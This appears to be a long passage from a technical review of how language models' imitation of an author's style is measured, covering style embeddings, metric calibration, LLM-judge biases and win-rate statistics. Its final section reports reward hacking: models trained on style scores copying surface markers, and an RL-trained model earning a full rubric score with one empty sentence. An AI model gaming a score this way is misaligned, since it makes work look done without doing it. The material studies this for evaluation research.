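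Wegmann and colleagues trained their embedding on 210,000 sets of three Reddit posts. Each set has an anchor, another post by the same author, and a post by someone else from the same conversation as the anchor. The third post is usually on the anchor's topic, so topic is less help in telling the authors apart.

*StyleDistance* (Patel, Zhu and colleagues, 2024) used shared features of style as a training signal, rather than shared authorship. The team listed 40 features, such as contractions, emoji, long words and the active voice, and had GPT-4 write 100 pairs of sentences for each. The two sentences in a pair have nearly the same content, but only one has the feature (or has more of it). In one example, training moves an active sentence about a designer leather item closer to an active sentence about tropical diseases, and further from a passive version of the leather sentence. The team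 trained the final embedding half on these examples and half on Wegmann and colleagues' posts.

The loss for each set of three texts is

loss = max(0, D(anchor, similar text) − D(anchor, different text) + margin)

where D is the squared distance between two vectors. With StyleDistance's margin of 0.1, distances of 0.30 and 0.35 give a loss of 0.05. Once the second distance exceeds the first by 0.1, the loss is 0 and the set no longer affects training.

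### How topic gets into the score

An embedding trained on authorship can still learn to recognise topics. Patel and colleagues found a set of three posts in Wegmann and colleagues' data in which two posts by the same author praise a Spider-Man game, while the third, by another author, complains that there is no Android version. Controlling for conversation does not prevent the same author's posts from sharing a topic, because it restricts only the choice of the other author's post. In 27% of the sets, both posts by the same author came from a single conversation.

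Wegmann and colleagues devised a test in which one candidate matches an anchor text only in style and the other only in content. For the fractions tutor, the anchor might be "Nearly! What number do 2 and 3 both go into?" The content match might be "That is not correct. Which number is divisible by both 2 and 3?" and the style match might be "Nearly! How many sides does a hexagon have?" An embedding that captured only style would place the hexagon question closer to the anchor. The table shows how often each embedding placed the style match closer in Patel and colleagues' version of the test, where guessing would give 50%.

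| Embedding | Formality | Average of five features |
|---|---|---|
| RoBERTa, with no training for style | 9% | 5% |
| LUAR | 14% | 3% |
| Wegmann | 70% | 22% |
| StyleDistance | 72% | 29% |

On average, every embedding usually placed the text with the same content closer to the anchor, although the Wegmann and StyleDistance embeddings did well on formality. The test is hard because the wrong candidate shares most of its words with the anchor. Wegmann and colleagues reported a higher figure, 42%, for their embedding, but nearly half of the items in their version of the test concerned formality.

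LUAR is less dependent on topic than its 3% suggests. *Can Authorship Representation Learning Capture Stylistic Features?* retrained it on texts in which a mask replaced every noun, main verb, adjective and adverb, nearly half of all words. The retrained model ranked authors almost as well on ordinary text as a version trained without masks, and sometimes better. LUAR's design can therefore work largely from style, though the usual version may not. LUAR also needs more text than a single sentence. In *Theory-Grounded Evaluation Exposes the Authorship Gap in LLM Personalization* (2026), LUAR separated pairs of texts by one blogger from pairs by two with a score of 0.76 from single posts and 0.96 from five posts together, where 0.5 is guessing. A similarity score for one eight-word message from a tutor would therefore be very noisy.

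When Wegmann and colleagues sorted posts into seven groups by their embeddings, the clearest patterns were in surface features. In one group, 97% of posts had no final punctuation mark, and in another, 90% used a curly apostrophe instead of a straight one. Posts by the same author fell into the same group 46% of the time, compared with 20% by chance. The researchers note that these patterns are also the easiest to spot by eye, so the embedding may reflect deeper habits too. But none of StyleDistance's 40 features is a teaching move, so there is little reason to expect a high StyleDistance score to mean that a model gives hints when the tutor would.

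A higher similarity score doesn't always mean a better imitation, either. Patel and colleagues gave people and style embeddings a sample of an author's writing and had them pick the author's real text over a machine's imitation in 675 cases. People were right 37% of the time, LUAR 38%, Wegmann 39% and StyleDistance 46%. Guessing would give 50%, so all of them usually picked the imitation, though Patel and colleagues present the result as embeddings outperforming people. A text written to match one sample can resemble it more than the author's other writing does, as happened with the imitations of Austen.

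### How a style classifier differs

An embedding can compare any two texts, even if their authors were not in its training data. A style classifier assigns a text a probability for each label in a fixed set, such as the 11 native languages in the ASTRAPOP experiments, and needs many examples of every label. Jangra and colleagues note that an earlier evaluation using authorship classifiers required at least 50,000 words per author. A tutor who averages eight words a message would have to send more than 6,000 messages to reach that total.

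Classifiers also learn any feature that separates their labels, including ones unrelated to style. One trained to tell Dickens from Austen may reach 99% accuracy by recognising a few characters' names. A high probability for Dickens means that a text is more like Dickens than like Austen, but the text may still not read like Dickens. This may be why the native-language classifier scored CPO's rewrites more than twice as high as SFT's, although readers noticed almost no difference.

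### Telling personalised text from generic text

Jangra and colleagues tested several kinds of metric on 636 items from short stories, lyrics, news, business emails, scientific abstracts, blogs, food reviews and Reddit posts. Each item has a reference text and two candidates, and the metric must pick the candidate closer in style to the reference. In the easiest test, one candidate is by the reference text's author and the other is a different kind of writing by someone else. In a harder test, the two authors' texts are the same kind of writing.

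In the third test, GPT-4o wrote both candidates. It first worked out a request that could have led to the reference text. It then answered that request twice, once with another text by the same author in its prompt (the personalised version) and once without (the generic version). The correct choice is the personalised version.

| Metric | Different kinds of writing | Same kind of writing | Personalised or generic |
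|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4.1 as judge | 0.961 | 0.807 | 0.678 |
| o4-mini as judge | 0.917 | 0.750 | 0.597 |
| BLEU | 0.869 | 0.700 | 0.631 |
| ROUGE-L | 0.854 | 0.673 | 0.631 |
| StyleDistance | 0.926 | 0.665 | 0.575 |
| Wegmann | 0.910 | 0.670 | 0.558 |

GPT-4.1 was clearly the best metric on human writing. On the third test, its lead over BLEU was not statistically significant (p = 0.18), and StyleDistance barely distinguished the candidates on that test. On average, StyleDistance scored the correct candidate's similarity to the reference 0.19 higher than the other candidates' in the first test, 0.05 higher in the second and 0.01 higher in the third.

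BLEU did better here than it usually does in style transfer. Jangra and colleagues think that longer texts give BLEU more chances to pick up an author's recurring phrases. They also say GPT-4o may have seen some of these old datasets during training and reproduced wording from them.

The third test assumes that the personalised text is closer to the author's style. If the sample in the prompt brought the text closer in only 70% of items, a perfect judge of style would score 0.70, and GPT-4.1's 0.678 would be excellent. Jangra and colleagues acknowledge this problem. They inspected the generated texts and found that they often lacked an author's ellipses, odd capitals and slang.

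Three annotators examined 396 pairs of this kind but were mostly undecided, choosing one text over the other in only 91, 35 and 43 of them. Even on those pairs, the metrics barely agreed with the annotators. On Krippendorff's alpha, where 0 is chance and 1 is perfect agreement, ROUGE-L reached 0.10, GPT-4.1 0.08 and StyleDistance 0.05. With so few decisions, the order of the metrics means little, but the fact that all the scores are low suggests that a metric's success at spotting personalised text is a poor guide to its agreement with readers.

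Combining metrics helped when the individual metrics were weak. A majority vote of BLEU, two versions of ROUGE and the two style embeddings scored 0.682 on the third test, matching GPT-4.1 at a small fraction of the cost. Adding GPT-4.1 to a similar group gave 0.697, which was not significantly better than GPT-4.1 alone. These scores are somewhat inflated, because the researchers chose the best combinations using the same items they scored them on.

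### Readers' ratings in ten languages

Jangra and de Wynter collected far more human ratings in their study of ten languages. Each of the 10,038 items contains two rewrites of a source text, and three readers rated both rewrites for style, factual accuracy, usability and leakage from the style sample. The researchers then compared 32 metrics with the ratings on about a tenth of the items.

Style was the hardest quality for every metric to measure. The correlations in this table are averages over the ten languages. The next column gives Cohen's kappa only for pairs in which readers clearly preferred one rewrite's style.

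| Metric | Correlation with style ratings | Agreement on clear-cut pairs | Quality after calibration |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 3.1 Flash-Lite | 0.40 | 0.52 | 0.30 |
| Gemma 4 12B | 0.39 | 0.49 | 0.32 |
| Claude Opus 4.8 | 0.10 | 0.13 | 0.24 |
| GPT-5.5 | 0.07 | 0.01 | 0.37 |
| LaBSE, an embedding of meaning | 0.07 | 0.11 | 0.43 |
| Verbatim overlap | 0.03 | −0.01 | 0.43 |
| All metrics combined | – | – | 0.78 |

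The style ratings from GPT-5.5 and Claude Opus 4.8 were much further from readers' ratings than those from Gemma 4 12B, a small and much less capable open model. The two larger models' leakage ratings were closer to readers', with correlations of 0.73 and 0.76. Disagreement among readers cannot explain the difference, because they agreed nearly as well on style as on leakage, with an average alpha of 0.76 compared with 0.85. Perhaps the larger models judge style more strictly than ordinary readers do, or by different criteria.

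A weakness of the study is that only its English style samples are original writing. The others are machine translations that native speakers corrected, and in at least seven languages the corrections changed less than 5% of the characters on average. Readers in those languages were therefore mostly comparing a model's rewrite with machine-translated text.

### What calibration changes

The last column of the table is the normalised quality score from Jangra and de Wynter's calibration, in which a set of decision trees predicts readers' ratings from a metric's output. They measured the average error on items held back from training and calculated

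quality = (E₀ − E) / (E₀ − Eₕ)

E is the error of the calibrated metric, E₀ is the error from always guessing the average rating, and Eₕ is the typical error when one annotator's rating is used to predict the other two. If guessing the average is off by 1 point and a single annotator is off by 0.5, a metric that is off by 0.8 has a quality of (1 − 0.8) / (1 − 0.5) = 0.4, meaning its improvement over guessing the average is 40% of the annotator's.

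Calibration changes the ranking partly because a metric's positive and negative correlations in different languages no longer cancel out. Decision trees can also use relationships that change direction. For instance, readers might prefer moderate overlap because too little leaves out the author's phrases and too much looks like copying. After calibration, verbatim overlap and LaBSE rose from near the bottom to the top, and GPT-5.5 overtook Gemma.

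The trees can learn these patterns only from human ratings. Without these ratings, a researcher would not know whether a higher overlap score was good or bad. Jangra and de Wynter used roughly 160 rewrites per language for each round of training, each rated by three people. A developer might also need new ratings after changing the training method, since a pattern found in SFT replies may not hold for replies from a model trained with PPO.

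A calibrated metric may also predict style ratings without measuring style. LaBSE mainly reflects meaning, and Rivera Soto and colleagues found that embeddings of meaning consistently failed at style tasks across the 96 datasets in STEB. LaBSE probably scored high here because it picked up something that accompanied good style ratings in these rewrites, such as how far their subject matter had drifted towards the sample's. If so, LaBSE would be a bad reward, because a model trained on it could learn to change a text's subject matter instead of its style.

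Combining all the metrics raised quality on style from 0.43 to 0.78, but on leakage only from 0.73 to 0.79. Jangra and de Wynter conclude that information about style is spread thinly across many metrics, while a single good metric captures most of the information about leakage. Using several metrics mattered more than which type they were. The LLM judges together reached 0.71 on style, and the overlap scores and embeddings together reached 0.58.

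The scores behind these averages varied widely between languages. LaBSE scored 1.0 on style in Filipino and 0 in English. Even the combination of all the LLM judges scored 0 in English, so it predicted style ratings no better than guessing the average. English ratings varied the least, which left little to predict. Filipino raters agreed with each other the least, so a single annotator was easy to match. Still, English was the only language with original samples, so the 0.78 is poor evidence that a combination of metrics would work for an English-speaking author.

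### Content that leaks from the sample

The leakage rating covers replies that carry over content from the style sample, a fault that a style score can reward. Suppose a model has a sample of the fractions tutor's messages about the ratio 3:2 and must now help with 1/2 + 1/3. It writes "Nearly! What do you divide 3 by to get 1?" The reply sounds like the tutor, but its question belongs to the ratio lesson. An embedding that partly measures topic may score the reply higher because it shares the sample's subject as well as its style.

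Jangra and de Wynter kept leakage separate from factual accuracy, which covers invented content. The two need different remedies because leakage suggests that the model has not separated the author's manner from the author's subjects, whereas an invented fact could come from any model writing in any style. Verbatim overlap alone cannot make the distinction the readers made, because it counts a borrowed "Nearly!" the same way as a borrowed ratio.

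Leakage is much easier to measure than style. After calibration, verbatim overlap reached a quality of 0.69 and LaBSE 0.73, compared with 0.68 for Claude Opus 4.8. Researchers who report a style score could therefore report leakage beside it with little extra effort.

### What a small gap between methods is worth

A metric that often disagrees with readers shrinks real differences. Suppose readers would find DPO's text closer to the author than PPO's in 60% of pairs, and a metric agrees with readers 57.5% of the time, which is StyleDistance's accuracy on the personalised texts. If its errors fall equally on both methods, the share of pairs in which it favours DPO is

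0.6 × 0.575 + 0.4 × 0.425 = 0.515

An advantage of 60 to 40 has shrunk to 51.5 to 48.5, a difference that would exceed the usual margin of error only with more than 4,000 pairs. With GPT-4.1's accuracy of 67.8%, the 60% share would become 53.6%.

In practice, errors rarely affect both methods equally, and adding more pairs cannot correct a bias. If PPO taught a model to drop its final full stops, an embedding sensitive to punctuation could favour PPO in thousands of pairs, whether or not readers cared. *Revisiting LLM Homogeneity Through a Multidimensional Lens* (2026) notes that StyleDistance gives one number per pair without showing which properties made the texts alike, so the score would not show that punctuation was the cause.

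Checking the result with a second metric helps most if that metric works differently. On texts by two authors of the same kind, Jangra and colleagues found that StyleDistance disagreed with Wegmann on 28% of items and with ROUGE-1 on 35%. *Consistent yet Contextual* (2026) reports high correlations among six embeddings, with an almost perfect one between StyleDistance and SADIRI. Those correlations compare how each embedding's variation is spread over its main components. They do not prove that the embeddings respond to the same features, but they are a reason not to treat agreement between two embeddings as independent evidence. *Theory-Grounded Evaluation Exposes the Authorship Gap in LLM Personalization* uses a better mix of metrics, combining LUAR on sets of five posts, function-word similarity, and an LLM judge that answers yes-or-no questions about five traits of each author.

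By this standard, DPO's lead of 0.012 over PPO on Reddit users is very weak evidence that DPO imitates people better. Its lead on native-language style is too large for noise in the metric to explain, but it could still reflect a bias in the classifier. DPO's lead over GRPO on novelists is more credible because it was measured with tools that weren't used in training.

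## What does a win rate show about style?

A win rate is the share of comparisons in which a judge preferred one system's text to another's. It is evidence about style only if the judge had to choose the text closer to the author's style. Even then, it depends on the other system and on the judge's preference for features such as length and formatting. DPO's win rate over RLHF can therefore rise without its text sounding more like the author's.

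### How a win rate is made

*Length-Controlled AlpacaEval* (Dubois, Galambosi and colleagues, 2024) describes a typical procedure. The model under test and a fixed baseline, GPT-4 Turbo, answer the same 805 requests. A judge, also based on GPT-4 Turbo, sees each pair of answers in random order and gives the probability that the tested model's answer is better. The win rate is the average of these probabilities, so a model compared with itself scores 50%.

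Other researchers count verdicts instead of averaging the judge's probabilities, which can give a very different win rate. If a judge gives DPO's reply a 0.55 probability of being better on every prompt, DPO's win rate is 55% by averaging but 100% by counting verdicts.

Researchers also have to decide how to count ties. When Xu, Fu and colleagues compared PPO and DPO on dialogue, with GPT-4 as the judge, PPO won 42% of comparisons, DPO won 30% and 28% were ties. PPO's win rate is 42% if ties count as losses, 56% if they count as half a win and 58% if they are left out.

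Leaving out ties can also make a judge look better. In *Reliability without Validity*, Norman, Rivera and Hughes (2026) tested 21 judges on human preferences between chatbot replies. Gemini 3.1 Pro matched 84.9% of the human verdicts that were not ties, but its Cohen's kappa was only 0.511. Norman and colleagues attribute the gap to chance agreement. However, if the two remaining outcomes were equally common, correcting 84.9% for chance would give about 0.70, so much of the gap probably comes from the ties.

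### The question put to the judge

The reply a judge thinks is better may not be the one that sounds more like a particular author. When a student needs help adding fractions, a judge of helpfulness might prefer the reply that gives the answer, 5/6, while a judge of teaching voice might prefer the one that asks the student a question.

Some published win rates measure the quality of a reply, and others measure its similarity to an author's writing. In Xu, Fu and colleagues' comparison, GPT-4 chose the better assistant reply. In the DITTO experiments and Lee and colleagues' study of 21 tutors, the judges saw a real text by the author and chose the closer imitation. Only the similarity judgements are directly about style, and language-model judges often disagree with human readers on those.

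In *Style Outweighs Substance*, Feuer, Goldblum and colleagues (2024) show that the two questions can have very different answers. They altered replies from a small Llama 3 model trained with DPO in four ways. GPT-4o-mini then judged each version against a baseline model's replies.

| Change to the replies | Fall in the model's score |
|---|---|
| Sarcastic tone | 96% |
| As concise as possible | 63% |
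| One important fact made wrong | 13% |
| Bland, repetitive wording | 8% |

A model that imitated a sarcastic columnist perfectly would lose almost every comparison of this kind, while being dull would barely lower a model's win rate. The researchers asked for an "obnoxious and irritating" tone, though, so milder sarcasm would probably lower the win rate less. Some of the concise versions may also have lost useful content.

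Feuer and colleagues also had four judges rate each reply's style, completeness, correctness, safety and conciseness alongside its overall quality. Across models, style ratings correlated almost perfectly with overall ratings (0.999), while conciseness ratings barely did (0.11). The style rating measured how good the judge considered the writing, regardless of whose style it resembled. The judges gave all the ratings together, so their overall impression may have influenced the other ratings.

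### The choice of opponent

A 70% win rate over an SFT model is not comparable to a 55% win rate over GPT-4, because the opponents differ. Even when models share a baseline, their ranking can depend on which baseline is used. *Investigating Non-Transitivity in LLM-as-a-Judge* (Xu, Ruis and colleagues, 2025) ranked 20 models by their win rates against a baseline, using each of the 20 as the baseline in turn. Only 20% of the models had the same rank every time.

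This happens because a judge's preferences do not fit on a single scale. In one case, GPT-4 Turbo and GPT-4o were evenly matched, and GPT-4o beat Claude 3 Opus 68% of the time. The Bradley-Terry model predicts the same 68% for GPT-4 Turbo against Claude 3 Opus, but the actual figure was 72%. The judge also preferred model K to L, L to M and M to K on 4% of prompts when the three models differed clearly in ability, and on 8.5% when they were close, as DPO and PPO versions of one SFT model are likely to be.

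The remedy is to compare every system with every other and fit Bradley-Terry scores to the results. With 20 systems, this takes 190 match-ups instead of 19, but comparing SFT, PPO and DPO takes only three.

What a win shows about style also depends on the baseline. If the baseline is a generic chatbot, almost any text that sounds human may be judged closer to a particular columnist's style. A win over another model trained on the same columnist's writing is much better evidence that a method has learned that person's habits.

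### How many comparisons are enough?

Telling a true win rate of 55% from 50% takes about 780 independent comparisons. This allows a 5% risk of declaring a difference when there is none and gives an 80% chance of detecting a real one (80% power). If d is the distance from 50%, then

comparisons needed ≈ (1.4 / d)²

The 1.4 is (1.96 + 0.84) × 0.5. The 1.96 and 0.84 are the normal distribution values for the 5% risk and the 80% power. The 0.5 is the standard deviation of a single win-or-lose verdict when the two sides are nearly equal.

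| True win rate | Comparisons needed |
|---|---|
| 52% | 4,900 |
| 55% | 784 |
| 60% | 196 |
| 70% | 49 |

If 30% of comparisons are ties and researchers leave them out, they need 1,120 comparisons to get 784 verdicts. Studies with human judges are often far smaller. Annotators preferred Petukhova and colleagues' DPO tutor to GPT-5 in 54.3% of about 35 comparisons, which is compatible with a true rate from 38% to 71%.

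Comparisons are independent only if one result gives no clue to the next. Turns from one lesson share a student and a problem, and texts by one author share whatever makes that author easy or hard to imitate. The usual adjustment is

effective number = N / (1 + (m − 1) × ρ)

where N is the total number of comparisons, m is the number per author and ρ is the correlation between results for the same author. Suppose researchers compare 40 pairs of texts for each of 20 authors, and ρ is 0.1. Their 800 comparisons are worth only 163 independent ones, enough to detect a win rate of about 61% but not 55%. Ten times as many texts per author would raise the effective number only to 196, and it could never pass 200. Adding authors helps much more.

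Lee and colleagues' judge preferred the steered reply for 58.2% of 2,623 messages by 21 tutors. If the messages were independent, the margin of error would be about 1.9 percentage points. If each tutor wrote the same number of messages and the judge's preferences had a within-tutor correlation of 0.05, it would be 5.1 points. The win rate would still be distinguishable from 50%, but the data could not reliably separate steering strengths with similar win rates.

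Researchers can avoid guessing ρ by resampling whole authors when they calculate the margin of error. Awuni, Achenie and colleagues (2026) resampled whole prompts in *Who Judges Matters*, because their 9,312 verdicts came from only 194 prompts. As with the ASTRAPOP results, though, resampling does not replace several training runs per method.

### Judges and length

Early judges often favoured longer answers. Dubois and colleagues asked GPT-4 Turbo for either concise or detailed answers and compared them with its standard answers. The model's win rate was 22.9% with concise answers and 64.3% with detailed ones.

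*Disentangling and Mitigating Biases in LLM-as-a-Judge Evaluation of Summaries* (Zarei, Chang and colleagues, 2026) reports a similar tendency in four newer judges, including GPT-5-mini and DeepSeek-V3.1. Four models summarised 200 science articles from the Guardian, and the longer summary won 74% of the comparisons. When the researchers held every summary to about a tenth of its article's length, the longer one won 57%. The winning and losing summaries then typically differed by about one word, so length can hardly explain all of the remaining advantage.

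Other judges react differently. Soumik (2026), in *Judging the Judges*, gave five judges 50 pairs of replies. In each pair, one reply was a padded version of the other, about 2.8 times as long. The bias score is the share of verdicts for the longer reply minus the share for the shorter one.

| Judge | Length bias | Bias towards formatted text |
|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.3 70B | +0.44 | +0.40 |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | +0.40 | +0.76 |
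| Gemini 2.5 Flash | +0.24 | +0.72 |
| GPT-4o | −0.04 | +0.10 |
| Claude Sonnet 4 | −0.12 | +0.68 |

Norman and colleagues found almost no length bias in any of their 21 judges, with correlations between length difference and verdict below 0.011. But the judges compared ordinary replies, which also differed in quality, so a judge that favoured longer replies could still show no correlation if those replies were slightly worse.

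The newest judges tend to penalise padding. Lukassen, Weisser and Silbersdorff (2026), in *Cheap, Consistent, Calibrated, but Biased?*, tested GPT-6.1 Sol, Claude Sonnet 5.5 and three other current models on pairs with a known better answer. Padding the better answer changed the verdicts of all five judges, although they had been instructed to ignore length. This may be partly sound judgment, since padding makes an answer worse, but it would still count against an author who writes at length.

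Model judges also rely on length when asked to rate a quality of the writing. In *An LLM-Native Psychometric Instrument Reveals a Self-Report–Behavior Gap Across 25 Models* (2026), language models' ratings of verbosity correlated at 0.87 with raw length, compared with 0.44 for human ratings. This suggests that people are better than the models at distinguishing a long text from a wordy one.

### Formatting, tone, order and family

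The last column of the table above comes from pairs of texts with the same content, one in plain prose and the other with headings, lists or bold type. Four of Soumik's five judges strongly preferred the formatted version. On 30 of these pairs, they chose it between 73% and 97% of the time, while two human annotators chose it 57% of the time on average. Such a judge would underrate a model that had correctly learned the plain style of a tutor's chat messages.

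Tone still affects current judges. Lukassen and colleagues used rewrites that made one answer cheerful, sad, angry or fearful. One angry answer begins "Seriously? Do I have to spell it out for you?" Across these and the padding tests, GPT-6.1 Sol's accuracy fell from 94% to 77%. The rewrites may also have made some answers less clear. But if the author being imitated is angry, a judge that penalises anger will mark down the better imitation.

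The best judges now show much less order bias, the tendency to prefer a reply because of its position. In the tests by Lukassen and colleagues, swapping the replies changed at most 6% of current judges' verdicts beyond chance, compared with 21% and 37% for two older GPT models. Many researchers use smaller or older judges, though. Awuni and colleagues tested judges from the Llama 3.1, Qwen 2.5, Gemma 2 and Yi 1.5 families, and 55.4% of pairs got a different winner when the order changed. Random errors alone cannot explain that, because a judge that picks a given reply with probability p, whatever the order, changes its verdict with probability 2p(1 − p), which is never above 50%.

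Order bias is especially likely to affect close comparisons. On Zarei and colleagues' length-matched summaries, judges that had to pick a winner changed their verdict on between 24% and 53% of pairs when the order was swapped. They usually favoured whichever summary was next to the article in the prompt. Repeating a comparison in the same order doesn't reveal this bias, because a biased judge can give the same verdict each time. In Norman and colleagues' tests, Gemini 2.5 Flash gave highly repeatable verdicts but had one of the largest order biases.

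Randomising the order of responses prevents position bias from favouring either method, but the bias still makes real differences look smaller. If a judge chooses by position in half of all pairs and would otherwise prefer DPO 60% of the time, DPO's win rate is only 55%. Detecting a 55% win rate takes four times as many comparisons as detecting a 60% one.

Judges also favour models from their own family. Awuni and colleagues found that each family's replies got between 3.4 and 8.4 percentage points more support from its own judge than from the other three. They also found that a judge assigned about twice the probability to a typical token from its own family. Allowing for this familiarity reduced the measured family effect by 61%, although this does not prove that familiarity caused the effect.

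If a judge favours models from its own family, DPO and PPO models trained from the same starting model should benefit about equally. Their training data can still give one an advantage. For example, GPT-5 may have favoured Petukhova and colleagues' DPO tutor over the GRPO one because GPT-5 had written the good replies used to train the DPO tutor. A judge that favours familiar text would also score imitations of a distinctive author lower, whichever method produced them, because such an author's wording is especially hard for a language model to predict.

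### How a bias can decide the contest

Suppose DPO and PPO imitate a tutor equally well, but DPO's reply is longer in 80% of pairs. Suppose also that the judge has the length bias Soumik measured in Llama 3.3. With ties counted as half, this judge gives the longer reply a score of 0.72, so DPO's win rate is

0.8 × 0.72 + 0.2 × 0.28 = 0.632

With Claude Sonnet 4's bias, the same calculation gives 46.4%. With 800 independent comparisons, both results would be statistically significant, but with a different winner in each. Soumik's longer replies were nearly three times the length of the shorter ones, so ordinary differences in length probably have a smaller effect.

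Which method has the advantage depends on which one lengthened its replies more, and that varies with the training data. In RLHF, the reward model adds its own length bias. *One Bias After Another* (2026) reports that an older reward model scored long answers higher, while several newer ones scored short wrong answers above long correct ones. PPO could learn either bias, and its win rate would then depend on whether the judge has the same one.

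Answer length has affected win rates on real leaderboards. In March 2024, a Mistral model trained with DPO had a win rate of 34.9% on AlpacaEval, and one trained with KTO had 33.2%. Both wrote longer answers than the baseline. After Dubois and colleagues adjusted for length, their win rates fell to 30.0% and 29.7%. Claude 3 Opus, whose answers were much shorter, rose from 29.0% to 40.4%.

### Corrections and their cost

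To match lengths, Zarei and colleagues had a program count the words in each summary and send it back to the model until it was within 10% of the target. Between 7% and 60% of first drafts met the target, depending on the model, so this required many extra drafts. Redrafting also changes the text being tested. Researchers can instead compare only replies that already have similar lengths, but this discards data, and the remaining replies may be unusual for one of the models.

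**Regression.** Dubois and colleagues fitted a formula to the judge's verdicts:

log-odds of winning = model's advantage + effect of length difference + effect of the request

Setting the length term to 0 gives a win rate adjusted for length. For example, if the model's advantage is 0.2, the length term is 0.3 and the request has no effect, the raw win rate is σ(0.5), or 62%, and the adjusted one is σ(0.2), or 55%. The adjustment brought GPT-4 Turbo's AlpacaEval win rates for concise and detailed answers closer together, at 41.9% and 51.6%. AlpacaEval's correlation with Chatbot Arena, a website where people vote between anonymous models' replies, rose from 0.94 to 0.98.

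The calculation takes little compute, but it needs answers that vary in length. *Anchored Preference Optimization and Contrastive Revisions* (2024) points out that the estimate may be wrong if a model never writes both long and short answers. A model that has learned to write a tutor's eight-word messages may lack that variation.

Judging each pair in both orders doubles the cost, but current judges are cheap. At the prices Lukassen and colleagues paid for GPT-6.1 Sol, judging 784 pairs twice would cost about $4. When the two verdicts contradict each other, researchers usually count the pair as a tie, which removes the order bias but also any real preference in those pairs.

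Letting judges declare a tie has had mixed results. Zarei and colleagues combined an "Equal" option with a prompt to reflect before choosing, which reduced disagreement between a judge's verdicts on the two response orders by 44% to 65%. Xu, Ruis and colleagues found that a tie option made order bias and cyclic preferences worse, but they used much older models as judges.

Human readers who do not know which system wrote a text may still favour longer responses. LMSYS's *Does style matter?* (2024) applied a similar regression to human votes in Chatbot Arena, using length, headings, bold type and lists. Length had by far the largest effect, with a coefficient of 0.249, compared with 0.031 for lists. If LMSYS scaled each feature to a standard deviation of 1, a response that was one standard deviation longer than an otherwise equal rival would see its chance of winning rise from 50% to about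 56%. Adjusting for these features moved GPT-4o-mini from sixth place to eleventh.

Human readers are also slow and often disagree. At two minutes per pair, three readers would need 78 hours between them to each judge 784 comparisons. The two annotators whom Awuni and colleagues retained gave the same verdict on 66.5% of 400 pairs. To judge style, readers also need to know the author's writing well, so the DITTO study asked the writers themselves.

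### When the correction removes the style

Adjusting a win rate for length makes sense when length is a distraction, but length can be part of an author's style. Suppose a tutor's replies are about 12 words long, the PPO model's are equally short, and the DPO model's average 40. Readers say the PPO reply sounds more like the tutor in 70% of pairs, entirely because it is shorter. If a regression attributes this preference to length, the adjusted win rate will be 50%. That is the correct prediction for replies of equal length, but it leaves out the one part of the tutor's style that the PPO model learned and the DPO model did not.

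The problem grows as researchers control for more features. LMArena's *Does Sentiment Matter Too?* added emoji and emotional tone to the Chatbot Arena adjustment. An imitation of a tutor should reproduce the tutor's emoji and warmth, even though these may be distractions when people compare general assistants.

Researchers could instead measure how far each reply is from the author's usual length, and test whether judges reward closeness or length itself. The test would need both terse and wordy authors, because if both models write more than a terse tutor would, the shorter reply is always the closer one. If DPO's longer replies win for both kinds of author, the judge probably favours length itself. If they win only for the wordy authors, the extra length is helping DPO match their style.

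## How can a learned style be told from surface imitation?

Researchers can tell a learned style from surface imitation by changing the conditions so that copying visible markers no longer helps, then checking whether the resemblance remains. They need several tests, because a model can pass any one of them by a shortcut. A model trained or selected on a style score may raise that score in whatever way takes the least change, which for most scores means copying visible markers.

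### Why markers are the cheapest route to a high score

The formula for RLHF's optimal model shows which behaviours are easiest to make common. Suppose a style score adds 0.3 for opening with "Nearly!" and 0.3 for asking a guiding question, and the two are independent. The reference model already opens 20% of its replies with "Nearly!" but asks a guiding question in only 2%. With a β of 0.1, the optimal model opens 83% of its replies with "Nearly!" and asks a guiding question in 29%. The rewards are equal, but the KL penalty for making a behaviour common is larger when that behaviour is rare in the reference model.

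Real scores usually give even more weight to surface markers, because a style embedding detects a missing full stop far more easily than a well-chosen question.

*From Lists to Emojis* (2024) reports that biasing less than 1% of the preference data towards a format significantly biased a reward model. Online DPO then exploited such biases, as did best-of-n sampling, which generates several replies and keeps the highest-scoring one. The paper's explanation is that changing a reply's format is usually easier than improving its quality.

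Reinforcement learning can take this to an extreme. In *ACTG-ARL* (2025), a model trained to write scientific abstracts got 8 out of 8 for a single short sentence. The sentence mentioned everything on the scoring rubric, which had no item for length, detail or style.

Selecting outputs by score carries the same risk, even without training. In *HyperStyler* (2026), annotators decided whether a rewrite or its source text better matched a target author. They chose the rewrite 59% of the time for TinyStyler, a trained style-transfer system, but 51% for a version that reranked its outputs. HyperStyler's figure also fell with reranking, from 61% to 58%. The reranking presumably favoured rewrites with better automatic scores. The drops may be due to chance, but annotators showed no sign of finding the selected rewrites closer to the author.

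### A winning score with no style transfer

In *Reformulating Unsupervised Style Transfer as Paraphrase Generation*, Krishna, Wieting and Iyyer (2020) built a system to expose this weakness. Given a sentence to rewrite in formal or informal English, it returned the sentence unchanged 40% of the time and a random sentence from the target style the rest of the time. The table compares it with two serious systems, UNMT and DLSM, and with the researchers' own, STRAP.

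| System | Style accuracy | Meaning kept | Fluency | Scores averaged, then combined | Scores combined for each sentence, then averaged |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Copy or random sentence | 58.9 | 38.9 | 89.1 | 58.9 | 7.3 |
| UNMT | 78.5 | 49.1 | 52.5 | 58.7 | 20.0 |
| DLSM | 78.0 | 47.7 | 53.7 | 58.5 | 18.6 |
| STRAP | 67.7 | 72.5 | 90.4 | 76.3 | 45.5 |

The random sentences accounted for nearly all of the fake system's style accuracy. The classifier recognised about 95% of real sentences in the target style, so a system that returned only these would have scored about 95% for style and beaten every system in the table. The copied sentences accounted for most of the score for meaning. The fake system's combined score was slightly higher than those of UNMT and DLSM, although no sentence it returned was a successful rewrite.

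The remedy is to combine each sentence's style and meaning scores before averaging across sentences. Suppose a copied sentence scores 0 for style and 1 for meaning, and a random one scores 1 for style and 0.1 for meaning. The averages are 0.5 for style and 0.55 for meaning, which look reasonable. Multiplying each sentence's scores first gives 0 and 0.1, which average 0.05. Only three of the 23 earlier papers that Krishna and colleagues surveyed measured performance this way.

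Combining scores for each sentence does not catch every shortcut. STRAP itself rewrote a remark about classes at "Ray Hubbard" in Shakespeare's style as "They do offer a course at the house of the Dukedom." The dukedom comes from Shakespeare's subject matter, and a lenient test of meaning could accept the rewrite.

### Are markers part of the style?

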